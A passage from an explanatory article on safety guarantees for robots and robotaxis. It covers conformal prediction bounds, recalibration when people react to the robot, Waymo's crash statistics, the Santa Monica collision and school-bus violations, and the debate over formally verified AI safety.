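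The bound follows from ranking the next trip's score together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new trip from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old scores only if it is among the five largest of the hundred, which has a probability of 5%. A poor predictor makes the radius larger but doesn't invalidate the bound. Because each score covers a whole trip, α is the risk per trip, and there is no need to add up the risks of individual steps.

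#### How many runs a small risk needs

The rank cannot exceed N, so a finite radius requires N ≥ 1/α − 1. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that, with fewer runs, the convention is to set the radius to infinity. The region then certainly contains the person, but it also covers everywhere the robot could move.

The data must meet a second requirement because the 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the designer might have collected. The designer has only one set and uses it for every later trip. With 99 runs, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting a radius that people exceed on more than 8% of trips. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence for the data actually collected. The binomial formula in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson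 and Panagou, 2026) gives the number of runs needed for such a guarantee.

| Risk per trip | Fewest runs for a finite radius | Fewest runs with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 3 million |

At 20 trips a day, 250 days a year, a million runs would take one robot 200 years and a fleet of 100 robots two years. The building, the robot's software and people's habits would all have to stay the same in the meantime.

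*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a shortcut that fits a curve to the largest errors and extends it beyond the data. The resulting regions have the right probability only under certain assumptions and in the limit of many runs. The shortcut seems risky around people because the rarest errors may have a different cause from the large errors used to fit the curve. For example, a thousand recordings of office workers changing direction are little help in predicting the movements of a child who runs out of a lift.

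### Why interaction breaks the bound

The proof depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under identical conditions satisfy this. Exchangeability no longer holds if the designer calibrates on quiet mornings and operates the robot at lunchtime, or if people react to the robot and the designer changes its plan after calibration.

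*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose the designer records pedestrians around a slow, cautious car and finds that they stay close to their predicted paths. The resulting radius is small, so the car can drive faster and closer to them. Pedestrians then react differently, and the recordings no longer describe their behavior. New recordings of pedestrians around the faster car produce a new radius, which leads to another new plan.

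*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can lead to a violation, even without people. The state is a number x, which is safe when it is zero or more. According to the learned model, x rises at the rate u that the controller commands. In reality, x changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers it. During calibration the controller always gives the same negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. The designer then uses the measured model error r as the margin in a CBF filter. At x = 0 the filter requires a command of at least r, which drives x below zero. The model error there is at least 2r, but the margin allows for only r.

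For static obstacles, *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a score that does not depend on the robot's route. The researchers calibrated a camera system that draws boxes around furniture, scoring each of 400 environments by the worst error across many robot positions. In 100 test environments, the rate of missed obstacles stayed within every limit they set, while a version that averaged over positions exceeded every limit. The method works because furniture does not react to the robot. People do, so the designer would need the worst error over every plan the robot might follow, which nobody can record.

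### Recalibrating in episodes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues accept that people react, but limit how much they can react to one change of plan. Their method proceeds in episodes:

1. Start with a radius so large that the first plan meets the required risk.
2. Plan a path for the current radius rⱼ, carry it out n times, and record what people do.
3. Calculate the error quantile qⱼ from these runs.
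4. Choose a new radius that covers qⱼ plus the largest change in people's paths that the next plan could cause.
5. Plan again with the new radius and repeat.

The fourth step needs a sensitivity bound. The method assumes that the motion of the robot and of the people is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in what goes into each rule of motion changes the result by at most a fixed multiple. It follows that if no command in the plan changes by more than some amount, nobody's path shifts by more than β_T times that amount. The new radius must therefore satisfy

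rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + β_T‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖,

where π is the plan and the double bars stand for the largest change in any command.

The new plan depends on the new radius, so this is still circular. A computer can search for the smallest radius that works, planning afresh for each candidate. Alternatively, the designer can assume that the plan changes by at most L_U for each metre of change in the radius. With κ = β_T L_U below 1, the smallest safe radius is

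(qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ) if qⱼ ≤ rⱼ, and (qⱼ − κrⱼ)/(1 − κ) otherwise.

Suppose the present radius is 2 m, the measured quantile is 1 m and κ is 0.25. The new radius is 1.2 m, which is the measured 1 m plus 0.2 m to allow for people's reaction to the 0.8 m reduction.

If a plan exists for the new radius, the theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration data, that the next episode's risk is at most α. To get this confidence, the method uses a slightly higher quantile of the errors than ordinary conformal prediction does. With 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. The correction is simple but crude. A one-in-a-million risk would require about 1.5 trillion runs per episode. Over 20 episodes, the 5% chances of bad calibration data also add up to 100%, so a designer who wants all 20 bounds to hold needs a much smaller δ.

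Each episode is safe at the stated level whether or not the radius converges. For it to converge, there must be a radius that recalibration leaves unchanged, and κ must be below one third, because the distance from that radius can be multiplied by up to 2κ/(1 − κ) in each episode. Under these conditions, more runs per episode bring the radius closer to its limit. Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they add no allowance for the next change of plan. Their argument relies on people's behaviour converging to a stable pattern, so it gives no separate bound for the episodes before that.

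### Results for the car and the quadcopters

The first test was a five-second simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The predictor was designed not to account for this reaction. With 1,000 runs per episode and a permitted risk of 10%, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed within it as often as required. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the allowance for reactions, the pedestrian left the predicted region in almost every run of the early episodes. Two methods with a fixed calibration failed in a similar way. However, leaving the region does not mean that the car hit the pedestrian, who was moving away from it.

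In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator, with 200 calibration runs per episode. The radius started at 8 m and the first quantile was 1.31 m. With κ set to 0.6, the formula gives a radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m for the next episode. By the fifth update, the radius was close to 1 m. The quadcopter made better progress towards its goal as the radius shrank, and had no collisions.

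This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because all four methods compared were 100% safe, as the other quadcopters had learned to avoid everybody. The convergence theorem also does not apply at κ = 0.6, although the radius did settle. Finally, the researchers calculated a separate 90% quantile for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. By Boole's inequality, this guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together, though the measured rate stayed above 90%. Scoring each run by its worst neighbour would extend the 90% guarantee to all five together.

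Both tests had a permitted risk of 10%, which allows an average of 100 violations in 1,000 runs. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but no designer could collect calibration data from real pedestrians at that rate. A hard safety layer would have to protect people while the robot gathers the data, so the data would come from people reacting to a robot with that layer running.

### Environments that shift for other reasons

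People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as crowding or poor light. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by measuring some visible sign of the change. A diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, is trained to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that sign. While the robot operates, it measures the sign, generates several hundred synthetic errors for that value, and takes their quantile. It then adds a correction for the difference between the synthetic errors and real ones.

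The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with one robot and two moving obstacles, in ten environments where the obstacles drifted sideways by different amounts. The visible sign was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model was trained on five of the environments. A planner with one fixed calibration often violated the constraint when it could not replan, and some violations still occurred with synthetic errors but no correction. With the correction, the robot was almost always safe in all ten environments and met the 90% target. Replanning during the trip also prevented many collisions, even where the obstacles fell outside the regions too often.

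The correction needs a bound on how far the synthetic errors are from the real ones. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be known without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from some data recorded in the new environment or in similar ones. The generator can easily produce a million errors, but it cannot produce rare behaviour missing from its training data. The method also leaves out changes that the robot itself causes.

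### What an average can hide

Even with perfect exchangeability, the bound holds only on average across situations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the regions may be too small for one group and larger than necessary for another. Suppose that 95% of trips take place on ordinary days and 5% during school visits, and that people leave the region on 1% of ordinary trips but 81% of trips during school visits. The overall miss rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but about four-fifths of the misses happen during school visits.

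The designer can calibrate separately for school visits if there are enough recordings of them, but cannot do this for every situation. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise concludes that conformal prediction cannot give a useful guarantee of this kind. A visitor who asks about the risk to a particular person on a particular trip can therefore be given only the average for a group.

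### When people's reactions have no known bound

The episodic method replaces part of the exchangeability assumption with the constant β_T, which is hard to obtain. β_T grows exponentially with the length of the plan if small differences in people's positions can grow from step to step. For a 50-step plan, the formula for β_T contains a factor of 50 if these differences cannot grow, and 1,164 if they can grow by 10% per step. In the second case, the radius can hardly shrink from one episode to the next. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from data, which adds another chance of error to δ.

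Some behaviour has no such constant. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car approaches at less than 3 m/s and waits otherwise. When the car slows from 3.01 to 2.99 m/s, the pedestrian's path changes by several metres. People make many yes-or-no decisions of this kind, so Lipschitz continuity is a doubtful assumption when a collision is possible. An estimate of β_T from a few plans may miss the threshold.

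A hostile person is even harder to handle, because someone who sees the robot's plan and then chooses the worst response follows no fixed distribution. They can behave normally during calibration and differently afterwards, and no number of earlier runs would reveal the change. A worst-case guarantee covers this person as long as they stay within the assumed limits.

Some methods drop the assumption of a fixed distribution and adjust the radius during operation. A simple rule adds 19 cm whenever a person leaves the region and subtracts 1 cm whenever they stay inside. If the radius stays within bounds, the rate of misses must approach 5%, because one increase cancels 19 reductions. *CoCoNav* (2026), a navigation method for crowds, uses a more refined update and obtains a bound on the long-run rate of misses. This bound holds even when behaviour changes, but it does not apply to any particular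 trip, so the robot could predict correctly in 19 empty corridors and be wrong in the one where somebody is close.

### Is a probability bound a guarantee?

Fraichard would not count a bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, since he holds that probabilities only let the designer minimise risk. That was a fair description of planners that trust a predicted distribution, but it fits conformal prediction less well, because its bound is proved. However, the bound limits how often violations occur over many trips. It does not guarantee that the robot will avoid hitting a person on a particular trip, which is an assurance that person may reasonably want.

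The usual reply is that strict guarantees are also uncertain once they leave the page. Passive safety holds if the brakes deliver b, the sensors detect everyone and nobody exceeds V, and each of these is true only with some probability. For the real robot, the proof therefore gives

P(violation) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails).

Fraichard's own strict guarantee has the same gap, because his analysis covers only reasoning errors. The reply is right about this, and a designer who presents a proof still needs to estimate how often its assumptions fail.

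A strict guarantee still differs from a probability bound in two ways. It depends on stated conditions, so a monitor can check some of them during the trip and the designer can improve them one at a time. When those conditions hold, it also covers every person and situation, including the school visit and the hostile colleague, whereas a bound of 5% per trip allows a collision even when everything works as intended.

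The designer can combine a hard constraint with a probability bound by applying the bound only to the assumptions. Suppose the designer measures the top speeds of 999 passers-by and sets V to the highest. By the conformal argument, the next passer-by exceeds V with a probability of at most one in a thousand, if they are exchangeable with the others. A robot that meets 50 people per trip then has at most a 5% chance per trip of meeting someone faster than its safety proof assumes. The risk of the robot hitting someone while it is moving is much lower, because that person must also come straight at it from close by. The hard constraint protects everyone who stays within V, however unpredictably they move.

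## Checking the claim against tests and collisions

Measuring how fast people walk supports only one of the assumptions behind a guarantee. An assessor deciding whether to accept the whole claim also needs evidence for the rest of it, and a long record without accidents supplies less of this than one might expect.

### What to ask the designer for

An assessor of the delivery robot should ask for the items in this table. The figures are invented for illustration.

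| Item | Useful answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The property | "The robot is at rest whenever it touches a person", with the formula | "Safe around people" |
| The assumptions, and how often each one fails | V is 2 m/s, and 12 of 40,000 people measured in this building moved faster | A walking speed taken from a textbook |
| The proof | A file that someone else can run through a theorem prover, with other people's movements in the equations | A certificate for a robot among fixed obstacles |
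| The match between model and machine | Brake tests on a wet floor with a full load, using the current software | Brake tests of last year's prototype |
| The response when an assumption fails | Staged runs with a dummy that moves faster than V, and a log of every alarm | A fallback that nobody has triggered on the real robot |

For the fourth item, the run counts given for conformal prediction also apply to brake tests. If all 59 of 59 test stops succeed, a designer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will succeed. Claiming 99% at the same confidence takes 299 successful stops out of 299. To claim more than that, the designer has to run more tests or set b well below what the brakes normally deliver.

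### What mileage can show

Suppose a car has an accident with probability p in each hour of driving, independently of other hours. In the paper that introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if p is below 0.1, the chance of driving 1/p hours without an accident is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. For small p, it is close to 37%. A car that averages one accident per million hours therefore has about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length cannot reliably rule out that accident rate.

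A longer record without accidents can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If p is the chance of an accident in any one hour, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n such hours, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. For a thousand hours without contact in the corridor, that limit is about one contact every 333 hours. Contact that often would be a poor result for a robot that works all day.

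Testing for rare events takes an enormous amount of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving, and assume the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing a rate of one death per billion hours takes three billion hours without a death, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph. They also point out that a new version of the software can behave differently, so strictly the count must restart after each update.

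A proof can make much of this testing unnecessary by narrowing down how a collision could happen. Suppose it shows that the delivery robot can hit someone while moving only if that person exceeds V and the robot then fails to stop in time. If nobody exceeds V in 3,000 trips, and the robot stops in time in 3,000 staged runs with a fast dummy, each probability is at most about one in a thousand. Their product is at most about one in a million per trip, which would take three million trips to show directly. The confidence drops to about 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The staged runs must also resemble how real people run at robots, and the proof's other assumptions, such as the one about perception, need their own tests.

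### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
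| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, with 7 recorded where the human rate would have produced 93.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The human crash rates come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

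Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. That gap is too large to be chance. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to nine, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths. It says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. If human drivers are involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It would need about 215 million miles if it had one fatal crash and about 285 million if it had two.

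That human rate comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

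This step reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the 4.06 that police recorded for human drivers. Only 64 of the 372 passed the test, which brings Waymo's rate down to 1.28, or 68% below the human one. For crashes with injuries, the study found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the human rate it used was less than half the one Waymo used. The agreement suggests that the reduction does not depend much on the method. But both analyses use crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo, so any error in that data would affect both.

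The comparison has other limits. Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by a similar amount. In Austin, the study found a rate 3% above the human rate, but this was based on very few crashes. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

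This record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same places. It provides little evidence about any hard constraint, because an assessor cannot tell from a crash rate whether the car broke its own rules, somebody else exceeded an assumed limit, or the constraint never covered that type of crash. The assessor has to examine individual collisions to find out.

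### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. When NHTSA (2026) opened its inquiry, it wrote that she had run from behind a double-parked SUV. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board gave a more detailed account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It wrote that five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, and that the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front.

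Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. By Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

These figures are enough to work out what speed would have avoided the collision. A car that brakes steadily at b over a distance x slows from v to w according to v² − w² = 2bx. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that just manages to stop must therefore have started at

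v = √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

So about 16 mph would have been slow enough. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare.

The car braked well, removing about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy, and an impact at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But Waymo's comparison appears to give the human driver the same starting speed. If so, it compares only their reaction times. A careful parent might have driven past that queue more slowly. If the model driver brakes as hard as the car did, the figures imply that it would have avoided the child altogether at 12 mph, even with its slower reactions.

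NHTSA asked whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also said it would examine how the system is meant to behave around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits.

The speed limit does not settle the question. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible but not established, because the car could have left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating at a gentle 1 m/s², assuming it took 0.3 seconds to respond and braked at 7 m/s². Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, however, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside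 Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder.

A hard constraint would have required a speed far below 15 mph. Suppose a child can run out at 3 m/s from a gap between cars 1 m from the robot's path. She reaches the path in a third of a second. To stop by then, a car that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can be going no faster than 1.6 m/s, or under 4 mph. No robotaxi drives past every parked car that slowly, so its designer must be assuming that people seldom run out, or accepting some risk that they will. The fourth RSS rule, to take care where visibility is limited, leaves the same choice open until someone sets the top speed at which a hidden person is assumed to emerge. The assumption that nobody will run out is weakest outside a school at drop-off time, and this car had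 just dropped off a passenger there.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA has published no conclusion and the NTSB has not announced a probable cause. The evidence so far gives more reason to criticize the speed than the braking.

### Collisions with stationary robotaxis

Passive safety guarantees only that the robot is at rest when a contact occurs, and crash reports show how often this still allows a collision. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed with NHTSA about a crash in Atlanta in September 2026. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when another car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo car reported a moderate injury.

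In another report in The Machine Record, from Miami Beach in July 2026, a Waymo robotaxi had stopped for a car pulling out from the kerb. The car then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary robotaxi. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The robotaxi appears in the crash statistics, although it did not hit anyone and could hardly have done more.

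Such cases are common. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, the automated car was stopped before 429 of the 736 crashes (58%). Among the 64 more serious crashes of driverless Waymo cars, the Waymo car was stopped before 28 (44%). In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo car 13 times, and a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle twice.

A robot that was at rest when it was hit can still be partly responsible, since a car that stops abruptly for no good reason can cause the collision behind it. Teoh and colleagues judged that automated cars struck the vehicle ahead in about 6% of the more serious front-to-rear crashes but were probably the main contributor in 13%. In at least some of these crashes, then, the automated car was probably the main contributor even though it was hit from behind. An assessor should therefore ask why the robot had stopped and how hard it had braked in the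 preceding seconds.

A head-on collision in Los Angeles in September 2026 is harder to classify. According to Waymo's report in The Machine Record, an SUV crossed an intersection at high speed, drove against traffic and hit a Waymo car that had begun to slow down. If the Waymo car was still moving, the collision violates the formula for passive safety, but it does not refute a proof that assumed a lower top speed for other vehicles or that nobody drives on the wrong side of the road. The report gives neither vehicle's speed, so a reader cannot tell which assumption failed or whether the Waymo car had time to stop.

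### The school-bus violations

Passing a stopped school bus is different because the robot itself breaks a rule it could have kept by standing still. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a bus while students were getting off. Because the fleet covered about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped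 for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 citations.

The blocking feature had not caused this problem until a change in the prediction software made it dangerous. The first known incident came on 22 September, within days of the new release reaching most of the fleet, so the millions of miles driven with earlier releases could not have revealed the fault. Staying behind the stop arm should have been a hard constraint, but the car could violate it to get out of the way until the remedy changed that priority.

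Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed another school bus, in Austin, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers broke the same rule by passing the bus.

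On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

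Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB's separate investigation may take longer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began.

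None of these violations appears in Waymo's crash rates, because nobody was hit. Counting violations separately gives an earlier warning, since a car that breaks the rule can pass many children safely before it hits one. After a repair, the designer also has to test whether the robot keeps the rule, because fixing one cause of violations leaves the others in place.

### The dispute over provably safe machines

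Some researchers hope to replace much of this testing with proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee control over such systems.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols and rules, whereas the physical world has no complete set of rules to reason from. He adds that even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. For a robot, this is the gap between abstract and operational guarantees that Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin describe.

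Defenders of verification can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, because they distinguish a proof about an agent from a guarantee about the world. "The robot commands full braking whenever a tracked person comes within the safe distance" describes only the robot's own program, so a designer can prove it for every input the program could receive. "The robot never hits anyone while moving" also depends on brakes, sensors and people. Mitsch and colleagues include assumptions about these in their theorems, so the theorems remain true even if the assumptions don't hold in practice.

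The school-bus cases support both sides. The rule "after stopping for a bus with active signals, stay stopped until the signals end" governs the agent's own behavior. The August 2025 release broke this rule, and trying to prove that the decision software obeyed it could have exposed the fault before any car used the release. In the January case, the software may have followed a sensible rule, which was to ask a person and drive on only if the answer was no. The person gave the wrong answer, and a proof about the software could not have prevented that.

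Dickson's objection is decisive against anyone who treats a proof about the agent as a guarantee of what will happen in the world. It has much less force against a claim whose assumptions are stated, especially since testing without a proof also relies on assumptions, such as that next year's traffic will resemble last year's. A proof also helps investigators after an accident. If the theorem is valid and the robot still hit someone while moving, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have been false, and investigators can check each one.
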